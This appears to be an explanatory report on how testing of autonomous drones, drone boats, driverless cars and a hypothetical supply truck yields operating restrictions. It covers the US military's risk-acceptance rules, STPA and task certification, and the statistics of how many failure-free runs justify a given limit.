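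Helsing rejected the takeoff figure and many of the other findings. The German ministry's spokeswoman said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, according to Kyiv Post. Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders and that Germany would not place a follow-on order unless Ukraine showed renewed interest. But Helsing said Ukraine was expanding its orders, Chomsky reported in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*.

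The HX-2 did better in a later trial during Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania whose results came out in June 2026. The US Army flew it 17 times and recorded 15 hits and two near misses. The drone's onboard vision tracked targets despite electronic interference, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. This is reasonable evidence that the HX-2 can work under jamming, but it doesn't show that the Ukrainian reports were wrong. The drones may have carried different software, and the jamming at an exercise may be weaker than at the front.

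### Faults between subsystems

Some failures occur where two parts meet, even if each part works by itself. The US Navy had several accidents of this kind in 2025 while testing drone boats. The boats came from two competing companies, BlackSea and Saronic, and other contractors supplied some of the control software.

In one test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and its investigation appears in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

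A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. As a hypothetical example, if the autonomy software sends a "stop" command and the boat's engine controller misses it, the software may register the boat as stopped while its engine is still running. This explanation rests on a single anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

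The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. Neither the Pentagon nor L3Harris explained the pause, and it doesn't establish that the company was at fault.

### Several machines at once

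The July collision also shows how one machine's failure can endanger another. A stalled boat is mostly a nuisance in open water, but when other boats are moving around it at speed, they have to recognise and avoid it.

A larger incident in May 2025 involved Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. As the Navy was launching 30 drone boats, more than a dozen rejected their commands and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel were still towing them ashore at 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

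Idling is a sensible fallback for one boat that receives a command it can't accept. An engineer who tested boats individually might record every such stop as a success. When many boats idle at once, they block the water and there aren't enough tow boats to clear them. Driverless taxis that stop in traffic can cause a similar problem.

Testers can look for interference deliberately. In two of the 12 Knifefish missions, the Navy launched an extra vehicle to see whether the vehicles interfered with each other, but DOT&E's public summary doesn't give the outcome. The Army had more ambitious plans for Air Launched Effects, teams of small drones that aircraft would release and that would reassign tasks among themselves after losing a member. According to DOT&E, the Army cancelled an operational demonstration planned for summer 2024 because the technology was immature. The Army later moved the project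 to a faster purchasing route, and DOT&E stopped overseeing it.

### Operators who misread the machine

An operator can cause an accident by misunderstanding what the machine is doing or is about to do. Reuters' source partly blamed human error for both drone-boat accidents but did not describe the errors. People normally treat a boat under tow as passive, but the one in the towing accident could still drive itself. If the crew believed that its propulsion was off, a clear indicator or a physical cut-off switch might have prevented the accident.

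Calling an operator's mistake "human error" can hide a design fault. If a display shows the same green light for "engine off" and "waiting for a command", someone will eventually misread it. More training might help, but changing the light would probably help more. The best-known deadly case of misplaced trust in automation happened in a war, not a trial, when Patriot air-defence units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

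### Why earlier stages miss these faults

Component tests can't reveal faults that arise only when components interact. BlackSea could test its engine controls, and a software company could test its route planner, without either learning how the controls respond to a late or malformed command. A simulator helps only if someone has programmed such commands into it, and engineers tend to model the faults they have thought of.

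Early test machines can also differ from the production models. A prototype of the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed tanker aircraft for carriers, flew between 2019 and 2021, and the Navy wanted to use those flights to support a production decision. DOT&E objected because the production design had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications, and because the prototype had used another company's ground station. The prototype flights could show that the concept worked, but they could not have revealed a fault in the new link between aircraft and ground station.

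Test ranges also leave out some real conditions, often for good reasons, such as the danger of a drone with a live warhead losing its radio link near a town. European companies have trouble finding airspace for realistic tests, which is one reason they take their drones to Kenya or Ukraine, according to Resilience Media. American ranges have more space but lack equipment. DOT&E wants more varied radio emitters to imitate modern jamming and safe places to operate several uncrewed systems together. The office had lost more than half its staff by late 2025, according to the watchdog group POGO. Of the 26 evaluations it reviewed for fiscal 2025, it rated the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limitations included safety restrictions, unrealistic conditions and unvalidated computer models.

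Reliability faults take time to appear. The Unmanned Influence Sweep System is a robot boat that tows equipment to set off mines. When crews operated it from a littoral combat ship, it was ready for use only 29% of the time, well below the Navy's minimum, according to DOT&E findings reported by Defense Daily. A one-hour demonstration could easily have fallen within that 29%. The Navy declared the system operational in July 2022 based on its own assessment, even though DOT&E had judged it unsuitable, according to DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*. In 2023, Navy officials said they were fixing, or planning to fix, the remaining problems in the wider mine-hunting package before its first deployment. DOT&E still rated the sweep system unsuitable in its fiscal 2025 report.

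### What operators notice that engineers miss

Engineers know how their machine is supposed to work, so they are poor substitutes for its users. They switch things on in the right order, recognise a harmless warning and restart a frozen program without thinking much about it. A sailor who has only the manual for an autonomous boat may do none of this. The sailor also has other work to do and may tow the boat, launch it beside a competitor's boat or leave it idling in a busy channel. These are reasonable things to do, but the developers may never have tried them.

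Operators can also report things that the machine's records leave out. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. After the May incident with the 30 boats, four sailors used a routine follow-up report to warn of safety violations and to say that Anduril's representatives had misguided them. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. A log file could have shown which commands the boats rejected, but not that the crew had stopped trusting what the company told them.

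Users are worse at working out why something failed. They may blame the autonomy for a loose cable, or themselves for a software fault. Some of their trouble will disappear with practice, as it did for the soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division learning to fly several drones at once. A useful trial therefore needs the operators' reports, the machine's data, and engineers to compare them afterwards.

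### The argument for failing often

Many makers and investors think public attention to failed trials is misguided. After press reports about the boats and about two crashes of its Altius drone during US Air Force tests, Anduril wrote in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot". Its spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the reported failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failures were a natural and intentional part of pushing systems to their limits. An unnamed source at the British defence ministry made the same argument about Stark to Resilience Media, saying that a company without failures probably isn't innovating hard enough.

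A crash on an empty range destroys one drone, and it may reveal a fault that would otherwise kill someone later. A company that fears bad publicity has an incentive to choose easy tests or keep its failures private, so the buyer learns less. Quantum Systems, another German drone maker, publicly acknowledged that its Vector reconnaissance drone had problems with data links and jamming in Ukraine. The company fixed them and became one of the more successful foreign suppliers there.

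But the argument applies best to experiments, and companies and armed forces often present the same events as demonstrations. The Navy designed the July boat test to showcase its best drone boats. The Kenyan exercise was partly meant to persuade senior British officers to use more loitering munitions. Nicholas Nelson, an investor at Archangel, told Resilience Media that buyers should be "a lot less forgiving" about poor performance in defence, and that pretending a product is ready can be dangerous. Ukrainian soldiers told the outlet that if a new drone works less well than the one it replaces, people can die while its maker learns.

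Outsiders also have trouble judging whether failures are too frequent. Reuters couldn't determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't provide the results of those flights. Two crashes in 20 attempts would be a much worse record than two in 500, so without the total, outsiders can't check whether the reported failures are isolated.

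John Ridge of the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in defence startups, suggested a better standard: whether a company learns from its failures and builds a better version. Testers can check this by repeating the failed test with the corrected machine under the same conditions. Stark's successful live-warhead trial in 2026 is a good sign that the Virtus drone has improved since its misses the previous autumn, but weaker evidence that it would now cope with Kenya's heat and rain.

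## How does a test finding become a restriction?

A finding becomes a restriction when an authority decides that a system may operate only under certain conditions. Before that, engineers record the finding, look for its cause and estimate how much harm it could do. The authority can then order a repair, restrict the system's use, monitor it for more evidence, accept the risk or withhold the system. It often combines these responses, for example by setting a temporary speed limit while engineers work on a repair.

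Suppose a trial of the supply truck shows that it reliably detects obstacles at 60 metres in dry weather but only at 24 metres in heavy rain. The truck is imaginary, but the steps below come from US military procedures.

### Recording the finding and its cause

The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires every programme to keep a system for reporting, analysing and correcting failures, from design until the equipment is in service. If a failure could hurt someone, engineers must also treat it as a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. The truck's hazard is that it may detect a person too late to stop.

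The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard for managing hazards, requires a hazard tracking system that both the manufacturer and the government can use. For each hazard, the system records the accidents that could result, the risk ratings, the remedies considered and chosen, the evidence that those remedies worked, and any decision to accept the remaining risk.

The engineers then look for the cause. Until they find it, a cautious authority has to restrict a wider range of conditions. For instance, if raindrops might be interfering with a laser sensor, snow and dust might interfere with it too, and the truck may have to stay out of both.

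Specialists who work separately can each miss part of a hazard. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that malicious sensor inputs could make it move dangerously. The paper proposes combining safety, security, performance and legal evidence in a single argument about the whole system.

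### Rating the risk

The safety standard rates a hazard by the severity of the possible accident and the probability that it will happen. In the 2012 text, an accident is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical accidents include those that could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. Marginal accidents include those that could make someone miss a day or more of work, and Negligible accidents could cause only lesser injuries or losses.

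The probability levels run from Frequent, for something likely to happen often in the life of one machine, to Improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
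| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The truck could hit and kill a pedestrian, so the hazard's severity is Catastrophic. If engineers think such a collision is likely to happen sometime in a truck's life, its probability is Occasional and the risk is High. A speed limit might lower the probability to Remote, which would lower the risk from High to Serious.

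The probability is usually the harder part to estimate. Under the standard, data on how often something happens is preferable, but a new autonomous system has little or no service record, so engineers often have to use verbal definitions instead. "Remote", for example, means "unlikely, but possible", and two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether that describes the truck. The standard also classifies software functions separately, by how much autonomy and control each one has, which helps determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test it.

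The standard is still in force, but it may change. The Pentagon issued Change 1 in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a briefing by two of its safety officials. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules from May 2026, still refers to it. However, the 2024 briefing also says that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it or adopt civilian standards instead.

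### Who accepts the risk

Testers report what they found, but someone else decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Department of Defense engineering instruction, that person depends on the rating:

- The programme manager, who runs the project, can accept Low and Medium risks.
- A program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, must accept Serious risks.
- The service's top acquisition official, or the Pentagon's, must accept High risks.

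An official must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. The safety standard requires this representative to hold a rank equivalent to the official's, which makes it easier for the representative to refuse.

These rules give a programme manager a reason to prefer lower ratings. If the truck's collision risk is rated Catastrophic and Remote, a more senior official has to accept it and the users have to agree. If the engineers rate it Improbable, the programme manager can accept it alone. The manager also answers for the project's cost and schedule, so an outside check on the probability rating matters most near the boundary between Remote and Improbable.

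In November 2025 the Pentagon announced that program executive officers would become "portfolio acquisition executives" with more freedom to trade requirements for speed, as Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025) reported. The Air Force changed the title on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). But the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, a Pentagon training body, lists no replacement for the 2020 engineering instruction, which sets out who accepts which risk.

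Some test centres have their own arrangements. At the Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the commander approves High risks under a local version of the matrix. The commander doesn't have to consult anyone outside the complex first, but Department of the Air Force rules require the complex to notify two higher safety offices within five working days of the approval.

One system may need several risk acceptances during its life. A truck driving in the rain on an empty range is less likely to kill someone than the same truck in a village, so permission for a trial doesn't carry over to fielding. The risk rating can also change after fielding if accident reports or users' experience show that the risk is higher or lower than expected.

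### Why a rule in a manual is a weak remedy

The safety standard ranks the kinds of remedy by how well they generally work. The table lists the best kind first and gives examples for the truck.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design | Use a sensor that sees as far in heavy rain as in dry weather. |
| Change the design to reduce the risk | Improve the brakes so that the truck stops in a shorter distance. |
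| Add a safety feature or device | Fit a rain sensor and a limiter that slows the truck automatically. |
| Add a warning | Sound an alarm in the control room when heavy rain starts. |
| Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Tell supervisors in the manual to slow the truck in heavy rain. |

A speed limit can appear in more than one row. It is a safety device if the truck enforces it, and a procedure if a supervisor has to remember it from the manual. Even at the same speed limit, the procedure can fail when the supervisor is tired, busy or new.

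Suppose that without a limit the truck has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal collision in heavy rain during its service life. If supervisors follow the manual 19 times out of 20, and collisions happen only when they don't, the chance falls to 1 in 20,000. That is still 50 times the one-in-a-million boundary for Improbable. Even if better training got supervisors to comply 99 times out of 100, the chance would be 1 in 100,000, or 10 times the boundary.

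The Department of Defense standard advises against relying on procedures, training, signs or protective equipment alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. It also bars engineers from rating a hazard as Eliminated on the basis of training or warnings. A hazard that could kill someone therefore remains at least a Medium risk in the matrix unless a design change removes it.

Authorities still use procedures because they are quick. Someone can add a line to a manual in an afternoon, while a new sensor may take a year to choose, buy and test. The standard allows such trade-offs, since it requires the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. A sensible compromise is to impose the rule at once and treat it as temporary.

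The repair then needs its own test. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98 Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires planners to consider the time and resources needed to correct faults and check the corrections before the next test or purchasing decision. If the schedule leaves no time for this work, the temporary restriction may become permanent by default.

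### From an unsafe action to a constraint

A trial shows that something went wrong in particular conditions, but the authority needs a rule that also covers similar cases. One way to write such a rule is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of keeping control of the system. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes four steps, applied here to the truck:

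1. The team decides which losses matter, such as a pedestrian's death, and which dangerous states could lead to them, such as a truck moving too fast to stop.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For the truck, this includes the supervisor, the driving software, the brakes and the sensors.
3. It looks for unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
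4. It works out how each unsafe command could come about, including through bad information.

When controlling a truck's brakes, for example, the software might fail to brake for a person, brake suddenly when another truck is close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes before the truck has stopped. Each of these failures gives a constraint. To prevent late braking, the software must start to brake while the truck still has enough room to stop.

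The fourth step is to work out how the truck could break that constraint. Rain may shorten the distance at which the truck detects people, while the software keeps driving as if the road were dry. This suggests a further constraint, that the truck must never go too fast to stop within its current detection range. This constraint doesn't mention rain, so it also covers fog, dust and a dirty lens.

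In a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, which the guidebook summarises, experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a *neural network*, a kind of machine-learning model. The aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but had not yet made its test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues. For example, some procedures for handing control between the person and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might have been dangerous.

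The findings led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. This is good evidence that the ordinary reviews had missed a lot, though it doesn't show how many of the issues would have caused an accident. Changing procedures is the weakest kind of remedy, but just before a test flight it is much easier than changing the aircraft.

STPA has two main drawbacks, according to the guidebook. The quality of the results depends heavily on who does the analysis, and STPA doesn't produce a probability or severity rating, so engineers have to rate the hazards separately.

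### Calculating the truck's speed limit

STPA supplies the form of the constraint, and the trial supplies the numbers. While the truck's software reacts to an obstacle, the truck keeps moving at its original speed. It then covers more ground while braking. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *a* the rate of braking and *R* the detection range, the truck can stop in time if:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

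The highest speed that satisfies this is:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

Suppose the truck takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². In dry weather, with a detection range of 60 metres, its speed limit is √(4 + 480) − 2, or 20 m/s (72 km/h). It travels 10 metres while reacting and 50 while braking. In heavy rain, with a detection range of 24 metres, the limit is √(4 + 192) − 2, or 12 m/s (43 km/h). It travels 6 metres while reacting and 18 while braking. The detection range falls by 60% but the speed limit falls by only 40%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

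These limits have no safety margin, since a truck at 12 m/s would stop just as it reached the obstacle. Wet roads also weaken braking, and if deceleration falls to 3 m/s², the limit in heavy rain drops to 10.6 m/s. Requiring the truck to stop 4 metres short lowers the limit further, to 9.6 m/s, or about 34 km/h. The formula also holds only for an obstacle that stays still and is visible from the full detection range, so the limit offers little protection to someone who steps out from behind a parked van.

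The trial covered only two kinds of weather. Without results for light or moderate rain, a cautious authority would apply the lower limit to any rain until testers have tested those conditions. It would also want to know how many runs the claim "reliably" was based on, since a few successful runs could be luck.

### If the truck can't tell that it is raining hard

A limit of 20 m/s in dry weather and 12 m/s in heavy rain works only if a person or system correctly identifies the weather. Suppose the truck drives into a downpour at 20 m/s without recognising it, and a person is standing in the road. The truck detects the person at 24 metres, travels 10 metres while reacting and has 14 metres left to brake. Even with good brakes, it hits the person at about 17 m/s, or 61 km/h.

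The simplest answer is to apply the 12 m/s limit in all weather. That removes the need to detect rain, but a 60 km trip then takes 83 minutes instead of 50. An army might reject this if slower trucks would spend longer under threat of attack.

A supervisor could change the limit by hand after checking the forecast, but the limit would then depend on someone following a procedure again, and this works badly for sudden local showers. A rain sensor would respond to the weather where the truck is, but testers would have to test the sensor too. If the sensor takes 10 seconds to recognise heavy rain, a truck at 20 m/s travels 200 metres too fast to stop in time.

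The truck could instead estimate how far its sensors can currently detect obstacles and adjust its speed to match, which follows the STPA constraint most closely. But the software can't always distinguish an empty road from one with an obstacle it has failed to detect. It would need to check its estimate against something, such as road signs at known distances, and would probably need an independent monitor to slow the truck if the estimate were wrong. Until tests show that this works, the single lower speed limit is easier to justify.

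### Certifying one task at a time

The risk matrix works better for known hazards than for situations with no test evidence. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of an accident at roadworks if the truck has never driven through any. Task-based certification deals with this by prohibiting each task until the truck has shown it can do it.

The Department of Defense guidebook presents the method as a change from checking individual requirements to testing whether a system can do the jobs its mission needs. Testers break a complicated job into smaller ones. For roadworks, these might be spotting the cones, obeying a worker's signal, choosing the temporary lane and stopping if the lane is blocked. They set measures for each, such as accuracy, completion time and safety, and try the truck in realistic scenarios that include unexpected events.

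Suppose the truck passes every part of the test except responding to the worker's hand signals, which it met in only three runs. It responded correctly each time, but three successes are little evidence of how it would do in general, so the testers withhold certification for roadworks controlled by hand signals. They could still certify the truck for roadworks with ordinary traffic lights, if it did well enough there.

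The guidebook acknowledges that building scenarios is slow and that the judgements are partly subjective. It also acknowledges that the method may need a lot of simulation, test space and expert time, and that the method assumes the system will improve and take on more tasks, which some systems don't need to do.

Real journeys also mix tasks, so the certificate needs to specify a safe response for when the truck meets a task it can't do. The guidebook lets certification standards change as technology and testing improve. This is reasonable, but two trucks certified for the same task in different years may have passed different tests.

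Kapusta and colleagues define *assurance* as grounds for sufficient confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". On this view, the restriction is part of the safety claim, so evidence that the truck is safe at 12 m/s in the rain gives no assurance that it is safe at 20 m/s.

### Where people write the restriction down

A limit has to reach the people who use the machine. For prototypes, the US Army issues the unit a *safety release*, a document describing the hazards of equipment it has not yet formally accepted for service. The Army Evaluation Center writes the release after identifying the hazards, checking the remedies through tests or analysis, and working out the remaining risk. *Safety Verification*, an older page from the center's parent organisation, the Army Test and Evaluation Command, describes a separate document, the *safety confirmation*, which follows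 developmental testing and usually supports a decision about the next stage of a programme.

Safety releases used to apply to one unit, at one place, until a fixed date. The Army has loosened these limits to speed up experiments (Sumpter, 2025, *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*). Some releases now have no expiry date as long as the hardware and software stay the same, and the Army has waived the requirement for others. A group release can cover many unarmed commercial drones with common risks.

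The evaluators have also removed what Sumpter calls "restrictive language". They now list the risk of each hazard with and without its remedy, and the unit commander weighs these risks against what the unit hopes to learn. An old-style release might have told the unit not to drive the truck above 12 m/s in heavy rain, while a new one might rate the collision risk as High above that speed and Medium below it.

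This is a substantial change, because the second version gives commanders information rather than a binding limit. Commanders know the ground and the purpose of the exercise, and may have good reason to take a risk the evaluators would have forbidden. But they usually know less than the evaluators about why the truck fails, and they are under pressure to finish. The new approach depends on a clear description of the hazard and a commander willing to impose a limit.

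For aircraft, engineers can write the limits into a *flight clearance*, which sets the conditions under which a particular version of the aircraft may fly and what it may carry. The Brimstone 3 missile needed such clearances before it could enter operational use on the Protector aircraft. Once a system is in general service, its operating manual usually lists the everyday limits.

Tactics and training turn those limits into habits. If trucks must slow down in heavy rain, convoy plans must allow for late deliveries, and supervisors need to practise changing the limit before they have to do it on a busy night. The Army is developing illustrated training aids about drone hazards for the same reason. When testers change a limit, someone has to update the manual, plans and training together, or one unit may keep driving at 12 m/s while another uses the new limit.

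## How much testing does it take to justify a given limit?

The amount of testing depends mostly on how rare a failure has to be. In the roadworks example, the truck responded correctly to a worker's hand signals in all three of its runs. A truck that gets hand signals wrong half the time would still get three in a row right one time in eight. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 runs without a failure. To show that driverless cars kill no more people than human drivers do, testers need hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

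### The upper limit after a clean record

Suppose the truck fails on a proportion *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. The chance that one run succeeds is 1 − p, so the chance that *n* runs in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

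p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the truck would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the runs without a failure. For large *n* the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
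| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A truck that completes 300 runs without a failure may be nearly perfect, but testers can't yet rule out a failure rate just under 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes ten times as many failure-free runs.

A restriction can reduce the testing a system needs. Suppose an army will accept one dangerous failure in 10,000 runs of a self-driving truck. If the truck drives alone, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. If a supervisor catches nine failures out of ten, the software may fail once in 1,000 runs, and 3,000 clean runs are enough. But testers then have to show that supervisors catch nine out of ten failures.

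### Applying the formula to road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used this formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a run, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

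Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To know the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

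The required distance also falls when people drive more dangerously. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, and that worse human record alone cuts the distance to about 224 million miles.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because the hypothetical fleet was so small. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones is right that a larger fleet would finish sooner, but it would have to drive the same number of miles, and someone would have to allow 100,000 unproven cars onto the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledged that it could be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were in use.

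### What driverless cars had shown by late 2026

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo says it is still too little for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in the areas where it operates. The company can compare more common events. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

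The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied Waymo's earlier driving. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles than human drivers did in the same places. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, so the figure depends partly on their judgement of each crash report. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their driverless mileage.

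In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) included the competitors by comparing types of crash instead of rates. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This method can point to manoeuvres that need attention, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash often.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less than human drivers on city streets, but much weaker evidence about any particular condition. The comparison leaves out freeways, for example, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to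 get around police cars controlling traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so even a perfect count of freeway crashes would have missed these incidents.

### A daylight limit from 400 runs

A good average can also hide poor performance in low light. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. The automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most matched situations, but their accidents were 5.25 times more frequent at dawn or dusk. The sample included cars with driver-assistance systems, so the figure doesn't apply directly to driverless cars.

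Suppose testers send the supply truck on 400 runs, 300 in daylight and 100 at dusk. It never fails in daylight and fails six times at dusk. The overall failure rate is 1.5%, which is a poor description of either condition:

- **Daylight:** with no failures in 300 runs, the upper limit is about 1%.
- **Dusk:** with six failures in 100 runs, the rate is probably between about 2% and 13%. At the bottom of this range, six or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the top, six or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

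If light made no difference, the chance of all six failures occurring in the dusk runs would be about 1 in 4,600. An authority willing to accept a 1% failure rate can therefore approve the truck for daylight and prohibit it at dusk. If the authority would accept 5%, the dusk results don't show whether the true rate is above or below that, so it would have to keep the restriction or pay for more dusk runs.

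Imposing a restriction usually takes much less evidence than showing that a system doesn't need one. If the truck had failed in three of its first 20 dusk runs, testers could have concluded that its failure rate at dusk was above 3% and stopped testing there. They would still have needed about 300 runs without a failure to approve daylight driving at the 1% standard.

### The trap in choosing a limit afterwards

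The daylight limit is convincing if the testers planned to compare daylight with dusk before they started. If they instead looked at the results first and then sorted the runs by rain, road surface, load and so on until they found groups with no failures, some of those groups will have had none just by luck.

A condition with 20 clean runs has an upper limit of 14% on its failure rate. If its true failure rate is 5%, all 20 runs will be clean 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time. With ten such conditions, three or four will have clean records on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. An authority that approved those conditions and banned the rest would believe it had found where the truck was safe, even though all ten conditions were equally dangerous.

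The same thing can happen with the exact position of a boundary. If the earliest dusk failure came 12 minutes after sunset, a team could allow driving until 11 minutes after sunset and report a perfect record within the new limit, even if it had made only a few runs in those 11 minutes.

Testers can avoid the trap by choosing the conditions in advance, or by treating a limit they discover in the data as a guess and testing it with new runs. They can also demand stronger evidence for each condition. To be 95% confident about ten conditions at once, they can allow a 0.5% chance of error for each instead of 5%. Each condition then needs about 530 runs without a failure, rather than 300, to show a failure rate below 1%.

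In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes causing serious injury or death in 8.6 million miles, which its safety page lists as a 100% reduction. The upper limit on their true rate is about 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. A fleet as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same record. The evidence from Austin is better, because 21 million miles without such a crash give an upper limit of 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17.

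### Independent runs, matching conditions and unchanged software

The formulas hold only if the runs are independent, the tests resemble real use and the system stays the same. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) notes that these assumptions often fail for driverless cars, although the results can still be useful approximations.

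Suppose the 300 daylight runs were 30 repeats of each of ten routes. If the truck does the same thing every time it drives a given route, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. Real runs are usually somewhere between identical repeats and independent tests. Varying the routes, drivers of other vehicles and times of day is therefore more useful than repeating a convenient run.

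The mix of test conditions matters as much as the number of runs. A quarter of the truck's test runs were at dusk. If the army makes half its trips at dusk, the expected failure rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure as an average over all the situations a vehicle may meet, weighted by how often each one occurs in real use. A taxi company can estimate those weights from traffic data much better than an army can estimate them for its next war.

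An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the truck fail to detect an obstacle. In 3,000 runs with random patterns, the truck has a 74% chance of never encountering such a pattern. But an enemy who discovers one can paint it on every obstacle, and the truck will then fail every time. More random testing would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not protect against this.

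The HX-2 drone reportedly scored 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster. By the formula, this result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 16% in similar launches, but it sets no limit on the drone's miss rate under Russian jamming.

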